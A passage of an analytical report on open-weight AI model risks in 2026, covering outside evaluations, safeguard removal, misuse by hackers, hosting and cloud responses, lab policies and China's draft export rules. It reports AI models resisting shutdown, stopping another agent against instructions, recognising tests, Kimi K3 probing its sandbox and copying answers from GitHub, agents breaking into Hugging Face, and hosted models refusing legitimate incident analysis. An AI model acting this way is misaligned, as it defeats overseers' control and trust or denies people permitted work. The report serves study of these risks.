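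The nine results available at launch matter more for open weights than the 31, because people can only learn from a later result what they are already exposed to. Neither Arab48 nor The Indian Express gives a separate figure for open models, though the researchers recorded which models were open.

Some companies test their models without disclosing it. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DIGITIMES, which relayed the story, could not learn the evaluation's scope or timing. Experts it cites say that Beijing's vigilance about AI risks makes Chinese companies discreet, because they fear damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore non-profit called AI Governance Exchange, said that for American companies, by contrast, publishing risk reports also helps with fundraising. If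 she is right, American companies publish more partly because they gain more from it. Because of this silence, Transformer could not tell three months after the report whether DeepSeek had tested v3.2.

Publishing only part of the results leaves a similar problem. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the company now called Z.AI, and rated nine of them medium risk. But as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out, the institute anonymises most of its reported results. A company choosing a model can't use such figures to find out which one to avoid, though a regulator can learn from them that the industry has a problem.

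An older comparison comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores developers on how much they disclose. Its December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report* awards one point or none for each item. DeepSeek earned four points on the first 15 items, which concern training data. It explained its use of machine-generated data and the purpose of its filtering, but did not name its main public datasets or its web crawler. Stanford marks strictly, and DeepSeek got no point for its methods of acquiring data even though it said it trained its V3 base model on web pages and e-books. One reason was that it did not make clear whether it had collected the material itself or used existing collections.

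These scores don't directly measure dangerous abilities, but the information would help in judging them. In the passage Stanford quotes, DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe others' rights. Readers can't tell from this whether the company also removed texts on weapons or hacking. DeepSeek's new promise to describe its data will help only if the description is specific enough to answer such questions.

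### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI published its study of V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November 2026, 104 days after the release of the weights. It covered five risk areas, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, manipulation and loss of human control. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the model had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, but in some cases resisted attempts to switch it off. It was also substantially safer than the April version, though Concordia warned that people with enough technical skill could bypass those improvements by altering the weights.

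DeepSeek paid for the work and, according to Concordia, promised not to review, change or block the results. Paid evaluators rarely have that much freedom. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (November 2025) described the terms on which outside testers of leading models could publish. Some could publish freely, but only about tests they ran on their own after release. Others had to let the company review and possibly redact their report, or let the company write the summary. OpenAI published agreed excerpts in its system cards and had final approval over them.

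A promise not to interfere protects the report once testing starts, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a sympathetic tester, limiting the questions or never hiring that tester again. One way to check for such effects is to compare the result with a test that the developer did not pay for. Fangcun AI's unfunded tests of V4.1 Flash-1017 also found better behaviour than in earlier V4 models, along with resistance to shutdown. The Straits Times adds that in one long task the model stopped another AI agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The two groups tested different models, so neither confirmed the other's numbers, but Concordia's findings were no more favourable than those of Fangcun AI, which took no money.

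Both sets of findings may be wrong because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reports that in June 2026 a Singapore laboratory found Chinese models recognising tests nearly as often as American ones, though they had almost never done so months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a shutdown test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or may resist because it treats the test as a game. An assessment should therefore report how often the model seemed to recognise the test.

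DeepSeek kept its promise not to interfere with the results. Metro Libre quotes no reply from the company about the shutdown finding. Eight days after the study came out, DeepSeek published the policy that commits it to summarising outside evaluations in its release documents. Other Chinese developers are also hiring outside evaluators. Concordia worked with Z.AI in September, and Tencent had Alice and Fangcun AI review the risks of Hy4.

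### How Kimi K3 reached GitHub

The other widely reported finding by an outside tester in 2026 concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3. It came from Frontier Security, an American start-up, though many accounts wrongly attribute it to the UK AI Security Institute.

Frontier was testing Kimi K3 on defensive security tasks in a sandbox that should have had no access to outside websites. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model examined its surroundings and found it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub. It then copied the test's public files and searched them for the solutions instead of doing the tasks. The sandbox's network settings had allowed access to GitHub. K3 attacked nobody, whereas models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently left their test environments and broken into real companies, according to The Next Web's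 *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

The British institute was linked to the tests because Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, the institute's free software for AI testing. Frontier called the open connection a leak in the sandbox. The institute called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the tool. It also said that it had no part in the tests (Insurance Journal, 2026). Three months later, Ding and Anderson still described K3 as breaking out of a testing environment "from" the institute. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's public incident register, places the tests in Britain. The institute's own published work on K3 was the assessment of the model's hacking ability that it carried out with CAISI before the weights were released.

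Frontier's evidence shows only that K3 took a forbidden shortcut when one was available, and that a high score on such a test may mean a model found the answers rather than that it could do the work. Yaron Singer, who runs Frontier, told Bloomberg that missing guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model". Copying an answer key is poor evidence of hacking skill, and K3 trailed the leading models in the hacking tests that NIST reported. Singer had a stronger point about availability, since anyone could already download K3, while the American models were either unreleased or tested with deliberately weakened safeguards.

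Moonshot did not immediately comment to Bloomberg or Reuters, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. After similar events, by contrast, OpenAI published an account of cases in which its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluations. It named the testers and distinguished the British institute's tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, from those of the security company Irregular, which were supposed to be isolated. It also disclosed that the models were tested with reduced safeguards. Readers can judge each case from those facts. Moonshot could at least have said whether it had seen the same behaviour in its own tests and whether it planned to train against it.

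### Reporting that safeguards come off

Concordia and Frontier both reported how a model behaved. Deciding what to publish is harder when the finding is that anyone can remove a model's safeguards, because a full account of the experiment would also show readers how to do it.

A researcher who finds a weakness in a hosted model's safeguards can follow roughly the same disclosure procedure as for a software flaw. She reports it privately, and the developer adds a filter or adjusts the model for every user. She publishes the details once the attack no longer works, because the fix has then removed most of the danger.

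Nothing equivalent happens with released weights. The developer can train a more resistant successor, but existing copies remain as easy to alter as before, so waiting 90 days achieves little. The instructions might become harmless once nobody wants the old model, but by then they may work on its replacement.

Saying nothing is no answer either. A hospital or a government department might go on treating refusals as a reliable protection, and developers might go on counting them in favour of a release. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the result, the cost and the model's remaining ability, while keeping the procedure for people who can act on it. For example, a report might contain these invented figures:

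| | Original model | Altered model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 4% |
| Score on a science test | 71% | 70% |
| Time and cost of the change | | Under an hour, under $20 |

Each row affects the conclusion. If the science score had fallen to 40%, the altered model would have been much less useful to an attacker. If the work had cost $2 million, few people could have done it. The full set of figures gives a buyer or regulator what they need without revealing how to repeat the change.

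The Financial Times came close to this in its report on Llama 3.3, as did OpenAI in its study of gpt-oss. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards held up under attack. *Security Stress Test* names the areas in which they sought harmful help, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and calls the results "stark". DeepSeek released a new version in August, so such a finding can still help a developer working on a successor, even though it can't fix copies of the April release.

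The procedure itself should go to those with a use for it. The developer can test its next model against it, and a hosting site may be able to use it to recognise altered copies. Government institutes can check whether other models have the same weakness. Having the procedure wouldn't let a hospital's technical staff do anything more than they could with the result alone.

Scientists have a serious objection to keeping methods secret, which is that other people must be able to repeat an experiment. If the teams that broke supposedly tamper-resistant models had all kept their methods secret, weak defences might have kept their good reputations. Secrecy also makes it easier to exaggerate failures, and some people who report them sell security products. Readers could see the limits of Frontier's finding because they knew about the open connection to GitHub.

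A second team can meet much of this need by obtaining the procedure under an agreement, running it on its own copy of the model and publishing its own scores. The original researchers can publish the exact model version, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and any harmless test questions. They can also publish a hash of the procedure, as Anthropic does with software flaws, so that nobody can quietly change it later. This is still worse than open science, because a doctoral student with no connections may never get the procedure, and somebody has to decide who is trustworthy enough to have it.

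The value of secrecy depends on what attackers already know. Software that automates the removal of safeguards is public, and so are thousands of altered models, so hiding the steps of one more ordinary case protects hardly anyone. Readers rarely need those steps, however. But if someone finds a much cheaper method, or one that defeats a tamper-resistant model or restores knowledge that a developer had filtered out, publishing it would give attackers something they lack. The researchers should then withhold the procedure, even if that hinders science somewhat.

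### Who can see misuse

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer knows little beyond the rough number of downloads. According to 程, DeepSeek will monitor public reports and research about its released models and accept reports through a published contact address. This is sensible, but the company will usually hear about misuse after somebody else has discovered it. 程 mentions no promise to publish the reports DeepSeek receives.

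In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson, who relay this, don't say whether the hackers used DeepSeek's own service or a copy of the model. If they used the service, DeepSeek could search its records, close the accounts and look for similar customers, but if they ran a copy, investigators would have to look for evidence on the attackers' machines and in the victims' systems.

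Many people who use open models never download them, though, and instead send requests to companies that run the models. Fangcun AI reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. FriendliAI and NVIDIA offer similar access to V4-Pro-0813. These hosts can monitor requests and cut off customers much as a model's developer does, and they could report the misuse they find. A careful attacker will avoid them, but many attackers are careless, and running a large model alone is expensive.

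When copies of a model run on private machines, the best evidence of misuse comes from the people who deal with the damage. Security firms and victims can examine an attack, police can examine seized computers, and cloud companies can sometimes connect an attack with a customer who rented the servers. Each of them sees only a fraction of cases. An attacker may also have used several models, or had a model write code with no trace of its origin.

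A useful misuse report would name the model and version, and state whether someone had altered it and whether it ran on a hosted service. It would separate what the investigators saw from what they inferred, and describe what the model contributed. We learn much more about the danger of a model's weights from a criminal who could not have broken in without it than from one who used it to polish an email. Public registers could collect these reports, which firms now publish separately, but someone would need to check the entries. The OECD's machine-written summary of the Kimi K3 test, for example, gave the wrong location.

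## Responding after another developer has released the weights

Thousands of people may have downloaded the weights by the time outsiders read the developer's test results. The developer can't take the weights back, but hosting sites, cloud providers, defenders and competing laboratories can still affect how much harm follows. They may have only days before someone sells an altered version.

### An altered GLM-5.3 goes on sale

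On 31 August 2026, within days of Z.AI publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a start-up in Palo Alto began selling access to a copy without many of the model's safeguards. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the start-up advertises the copy for offensive hacking and security testing that other models refuse. The start-up also claims that the copy reasons, programs and uses tools as well as the original.

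A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the seller's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can add their own filters, but the company had no robust identity checks in early September, according to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report. Wright (2026) reports in Gizmodo that when TechCrunch tried the service, the model agreed to write code for stealing passwords saved in Chrome and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. Wright doesn't say whether anyone checked that the answers would work.

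One of the founders argues that defenders have to imitate attackers, and do it fast, to prepare for them. Some security firms find such a model useful for testing their clients' systems, while others prefer to fine-tune an ordinary one themselves.

Anyone can download altered models for free, so the company selling access to them mainly helps people who lack the hardware to run a large one. Even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. People who buy access use the company's accounts and servers, so it could watch for misuse much as Z.AI does on its own service. But in October it launched a cheaper model based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 and advertised that it keeps no record of what customers send or receive.

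Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* predicted a black market in access to strong open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. The Palo Alto company trades openly, so others, possibly including Z.AI, can at least put pressure on it. Hugging Face lists GLM-5.3 under Z.AI's own licence, whereas GLM-5.2 came with the permissive MIT licence. If the new terms forbid this kind of resale, Z.AI could sue the company, although a lawsuit would not stop anonymous sellers.

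### Hosting sites

A hosting site can refuse an altered model, remove it later or require people to register before downloading it. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking.

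A month later, the same uploader still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions to get the files. The uploader claims this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other models on the site were also openly advertised for attacks, and one model's creators claim to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

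The word "designed" in the policy may be part of the explanation. Someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for attacks, so the clearest evidence of a forbidden purpose is how the uploader advertises it. If Hugging Face relies on that evidence, an uploader can comply by choosing a name that doesn't suggest attacks.

A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to dodge. For example, the site could require proof of identity for any altered version of the few open models that are best at hacking. It could identify those models from comparisons that government testers have begun to publish. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model for cyber tasks. The drawback is that lawful users would also have to identify themselves or go elsewhere.

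None of this stops a skilled attacker, who can download the original model and alter it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that, but told Stokel-Walker that distributing already altered versions to everyone is a different matter. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain why refusals are easy to remove, said he felt torn about whether the site should allow those versions.

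### Cloud providers

Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models because few people can run them at home. A company that runs GLM-5.3 for its customers can add filters, refuse to run altered versions and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A company that only rents out servers usually sees much less of what customers do with them, but it still knows who is paying.

The amount of computing an attack uses could help a provider notice it. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike investigated in October, the agents planning the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That is a lot for one customer, but a popular model, V4.1 Flash-1017, handled about 24,000 times as much on OpenRouter in a single week. A provider would therefore have to examine individual accounts rather than total traffic, and some of the heavy users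 it found would be software companies with programming agents.

A provider would then have to tell an attack from a lawful security test, which can involve exactly the same commands. CrowdStrike found four hacking groups that exploited this, often persuading AI models that they were doing authorised testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). Providers can ask customers for evidence, such as a contract with the organisation being tested. This would inconvenience honest testers somewhat and send some attackers to providers that don't ask.

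### Defenders, and the break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders have to assume that attackers have the new model. After its October investigation, CrowdStrike advised organisations to patch equipment that faces the internet, replace keys and passwords after any suspected leak, and put detection software on every server, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. CrowdStrike sells detection software, but the advice is sound and standard, and many organisations were already slow to follow it. Attacks can now move faster. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human attacker typically types up to 40 commands an hour, while the agents in this campaign could exceed 1,500.

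Defenders can use the released model too. The best-known example is from July 2026, when AI agents that turned out to be OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's response.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring spotted the intrusion. To find out what the attackers had done, staff sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading hosted models for analysis. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers, so they didn't have to send any of the attackers' data outside the company. With it they reconstructed the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys,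 in hours rather than the usual days.

This is good evidence that open models can be useful to defenders in an emergency. A practitioner at Suzu Labs has had the same problem as Hugging Face. He told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly refused legitimate analysis.

But the incident supports less than has been claimed. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters story, says Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to rein in the agent. Hugging Face credits the model only with the analysis. The company's staff removed the intruder by closing the security hole, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. This is also a single incident, described by a company whose business depends on open models, and nobody measured how much worse the outcome would have been without GLM-5.2. The attacking agents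 belonged to OpenAI, so the break-in provides no evidence about how often criminals benefit from open weights. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Within a week of the disclosure, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. That should prevent some refusals next time. The programme doesn't help a company that OpenAI hasn't approved before an attack begins, or one that can't let the evidence leave its own network.

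### Attacks in 14 countries

The most detailed evidence about attackers comes from a campaign that CrowdStrike reported on 29 October. CrowdStrike attributes it to a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China. Over 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. It used ARTEX, a freely available security-testing program in which several AI agents work in parallel, and ran it mainly on a DeepSeek model.

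CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140 of their targets. This figure combines confirmed break-ins with cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. It confirmed further activity inside the network, such as installing a back door, at nine organisations. Compromising nine foreign ministries and companies in eleven days would still be serious, but nine is far fewer than 140. CrowdStrike's report cites no government or victim that confirms the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

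The transcripts include instructions in Chinese from a human operator, who at one point told the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software. So the campaign shows that a DeepSeek model was good enough to let people with hacking skills attack many targets at once. It is weaker evidence about what novices could do with the model, and many release rules are meant to guard against novices.

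The VAPOR PANDA case may not involve open weights. The summary of CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", which could mean the group paid for a hosted service instead of running its own copy. If it did, withholding the weights would have made no difference. The published accounts don't mention anyone removing the model's safeguards.

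The campaign also doesn't show what the group would have done without DeepSeek. Vapor Panda had been spying on governments and companies since 2021, long before it used AI in this way. The four groups that CrowdStrike described earlier in October mostly used versions of Claude, a hosted model, and used DeepSeek's open models less. Their attacks ran from May to August and reached health-care organisations in Argentina and government targets in Brazil and Colombia. Attackers who are denied one model can evidently often get help from another.

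This evidence doesn't show that Claude is the more dangerous of the two. All four groups had left their servers open to view, and Vapor Panda's control server was also exposed at times, which is how CrowdStrike obtained the transcripts. Attackers who run a model privately on a secured machine are much less likely to appear in this evidence, and open weights matter most to such attackers. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. The increase is alarming, but the published count doesn't separate open models from hosted ones.

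### What the July letter adds

In July, more than 70 companies defended open weights in a letter. The same month, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open models. The letter's main security argument is that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond.

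The letter shows that a large part of the industry wants open models to stay legal. Its reason is plausible, and the break-in at Hugging Face illustrates it well. But the number of signatories doesn't measure the effect on security, and some signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Google and Microsoft rent out computers to run them.

Defenders may need comparable models, but this is also a weaker reason to release weights than the companies suggest, because a developer could meet much of that need by giving defenders hosted access without the usual refusals. The distinct advantages of open weights are that defenders can keep their data on their own systems and use the model without anyone's permission, and attackers get the same advantages.

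To estimate the net effect, researchers would need to know how often having the weights enabled attackers to succeed, and how often it enabled defenders to prevent or limit an attack. Both depend on what the attackers or defenders would have used otherwise. Hugging Face's disclosure comes fairly close to showing this for one defender, because the alternatives had just failed. There is no equally good evidence about attackers. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that capable AI helps both sides, but it doesn't show which side gains more from being able to download it.

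### How one release changes other laboratories' rules

A strong open release also affects what other laboratories allow themselves to do. It makes comparison rules easier to pass, and it can trigger the exceptions for competitors' behaviour in some companies' safety policies.

OpenAI's exception is in the version of its Preparedness Framework that it published in April 2025. It covers the case in which another frontier developer builds or releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself, but it has to meet several conditions:

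- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to back up that claim.

The second condition matters most when the competitor has published weights. Users can remove almost all of an open model's safeguards, so OpenAI can very easily be more protective than that. If it relied on the last condition alone, it could drop most of its protections and still comply.

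GLM-5.3 seems to be the kind of release OpenAI's exception was meant for. Fasano and colleagues describe it as having no meaningful safeguards against misuse, and report that simple attacks that worked on it failed on protected Claude models. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the exception. It launched GPT-6 Astra within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, with the advanced hacking functions closed to most users. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the exception may be changed or dropped.

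Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, and would then acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

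Under that rule, a rival can weaken Anthropic's commitment just by catching up, because the commitment depends on the size of Anthropic's lead and not on the quality of anyone's safeguards. But the rule concerns development, so Anthropic can still restrict access to its models, including Mythos Preview, however good open models become.

The danger of all such exceptions is that one can lead to another. A careless release might lead one laboratory to relax its safeguards, and a second laboratory might then treat that decision as a further reason to relax its own. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down if the company applied them strictly, since it would have to explain itself publicly each time.

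So far, no laboratory appears to have said that it loosened or tightened access because an open model had caught up. The closest case is OpenAI's decision to give Hugging Face, a defender, wider access after an open model had just done a job that hosted models had refused. OpenAI did not change the rules for everyone else. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot moved towards restricting access more in the autumn, but Ding and Anderson link this to a Chinese proposal on exports.

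### Is one laboratory's restraint pointless?

Opponents of holding models back often argue that attackers will download a competitor's model instead, so the cautious company loses customers without making anyone safer.

Withholding a model makes little difference when an equally capable one is already available and just as cheap to run. It also makes little difference when a hosting site takes down one of several identical copies.

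However, claims that one model has matched another often rest on a single test. When Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3, it compared the model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported the comparison figures, which nobody had verified independently.

| Z.AI's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
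| Finding flaws and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The rows after the first show that Mythos 5 was still much better at the part that does the damage, completing nearly twice as many tasks in six hours. Only the first row suggests that Anthropic's restrictions had become useless. Z.AI had an incentive to make the gap between the models look small, so the true gap may be larger. SecureWorld's *Alert* had already urged scepticism about the exact scores in comparisons of GLM-5.2 with Mythos, while accepting that the gap was closing.

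Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed one open model on Moonshot's hacking test but was well ahead of another at exploiting flaws in Chrome. Developers therefore have to check separately, for each dangerous skill, whether a model with released weights already matches theirs. Restraint is worthwhile if their model is ahead of every released model on at least one skill that matters.

Restraint can also be useful when other developers are certain to catch up, as long as someone uses the extra time. Project Glasswing gave defenders this kind of head start, but the backlog of unpatched flaws made it less useful.

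The time one company can gain depends on how many others are close behind. Suppose each rival able to publish a comparable model has a 20% chance of doing so each month, independently of the others.

| Rivals willing to publish | Chance that at least one publishes in a month | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four | 59% | 1.7 months |
| Two | 36% | 2.8 months |
| One | 20% | 5 months |

With four rivals, a company that waits alone gains less than two months on average. If its example persuades three of them to wait as well, it gains five months. The probabilities used here are invented, and real rivals are not independent, since they use similar methods and hire from one another. Still, the calculation shows why the argument that waiting is pointless is most persuasive when there are many rivals, and why it depends on assuming that none of them will follow.

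Some developers seem to have followed Z.AI's example after it delayed GLM-5.3. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously justified holding back weights publicly on safety grounds. Within about three months, Moonshot and Tencent had left hacking material out of their models' training, and Alibaba had kept the weights of its flagship.

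It's hard to know how much of this was imitation. The Chinese commerce ministry's published proposal for export restrictions probably doesn't explain Moonshot's choice of training material, though it gave companies good reason to act before the restrictions took effect. The ministry published it in October, and Moonshot must have chosen the material some time before it introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Moonshot may have known the proposal was coming, or it may have drawn its own conclusions from GLM-5.3.

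A more serious objection is that restraint can backfire. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, and the Palo Alto company is now selling to people with that complaint. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that legitimate defenders are at a disadvantage if safety rules restrict them while attackers have capable models. Saxe makes the same criticism of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos.

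These are good reasons to change how laboratories restrict their models, but much weaker reasons to publish the weights. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, proposed that American laboratories replace blanket refusals with access that depends on who the user is. A company could then give verified defenders broad access without releasing the weights of its best hacking model. This would leave out people who can't prove who they are or can't send their data to anyone else.

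### Preparing for wide availability

Others think the effort should go into living with widely available models. Saxe argues that attackers already have such models and, since GLM-5.2, can run long hacking jobs where nobody is watching. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote after the July break-in that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". His company more modestly advises organisations to choose a capable model that runs on their own machines and to test it before they need it.

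Z.AI justified publishing GLM-5.3 partly by arguing that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control advanced defensive tools, and that volunteer programmers and small security teams need them too. It still planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it can enforce that restriction only on its own service.

At an event in Hong Kong in November 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent responded by reducing Hy4's hacking ability before release, so it was at least not treating wide availability as a reason to give up on precautions.

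Preparation works best where defenders can fix the weakness. In October researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites. Some sites went offline while their owners installed the fix, and OpenAI announced an international effort to find similar flaws before attackers do. The cheaper altered model went on sale the same week. Sites that had installed the fix by then were protected from attacks using those two flaws, whichever model the attacker used.

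Vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch, which can reach millions of people within days. A laboratory that publishes a model with dangerous biological skills therefore can't count on defenders catching up in the following months. This makes the case for preparing instead of withholding much stronger for hacking than for biological misuse, the danger that Yao expects next.

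Even for hacking, the choice is partly a false one, because holding a model back can give defenders time to prepare. A laboratory that believes wide availability is inevitable still has to decide whether to release its model now or after defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities.

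## Laws and government pressure on open releases

Developers adopted most of the practices described so far voluntarily. OpenAI chose to run a worst-case test on gpt-oss, and Z.AI chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. By December 2026, some governments required some of these practices, mainly from developers of the largest models, and China had proposed controls on publishing weights.

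| Practice | European Union | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Required for models with "systemic risk" | Voluntary at federal level | Mostly guidance, with binding rules for services offered to the public in China |
| Publishing a safety framework | Documents go to the regulator | Required of large developers in California | Voluntary |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required for models with systemic risk | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027 | General cybersecurity rules |
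| Permission to publish weights | Not needed | Not needed | Registration for listed technologies; licences proposed |

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It also requires companies to register before they export anything on the proposed list.

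Only the registration duty is in force. Consultation on the catalogue closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) stresses that registering a technology is not the same as getting an export licence for it. Registration lets the ministry see what is leaving the country, and the duty applies to licensing a model's weights to someone abroad.

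The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them. The entry closest to hacking covers AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it reaches set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, this entry also covers escaping from sandboxes and self-replication. The ban would also apply to models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, and to high-performance agents used in places such as defence networks.

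AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence, since defenders use it too. So would the core technology of leading models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model counts as leading if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (the individual calculations a computer performs)
- it has at least two trillion parameters
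- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3, had met the second condition, and K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has since met it too. A developer could avoid that condition by building a slightly smaller model.

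The top-ten condition is much broader. The draft counts rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, and it doesn't specify whose rankings count. A cheap model could therefore need a licence because it is popular or scores well on safety, which makes the condition a poor measure of danger. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on hacking tools as protecting the state.

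Training data can also bring a model under the rules. A model trained on "important data", a category below core data, would need a licence even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions, one for data that anyone can lawfully obtain and one for models that meet further safety conditions and have no more than 0.1% important data in their training data.

### Whether publishing weights is an export

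The draft seems to treat the first publication of a restricted model as an export, but the government intends to approve it almost at once. In answers published with the announcement, the ministry promises automatic licences and other easier procedures for open-sourcing, and says that technology already in the public domain will fall outside the controls. So a developer would need an automatic licence on the day it uploads the weights, and after that anyone could copy them without one.

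Nobody knows yet how automatic the licence would be. Colville notes that China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, which usually take ten working days, but that no procedure exists for technology exports. A ten-day wait would be about as long as Moonshot's gap between hosting K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. He thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases for now. They could still use the licence to delay or block one later.

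The easier procedure applies only to restricted technologies, so a company that built an attack tool on the banned list could not get an automatic licence to publish it. But according to Akin, the public-domain exemption covers every AI entry, including the banned ones. The first upload could then be illegal while the resulting copies were outside the export rules. ChinaTalk notes the more immediate problem that companies have a reason to rush out models above the thresholds before the rules become final.

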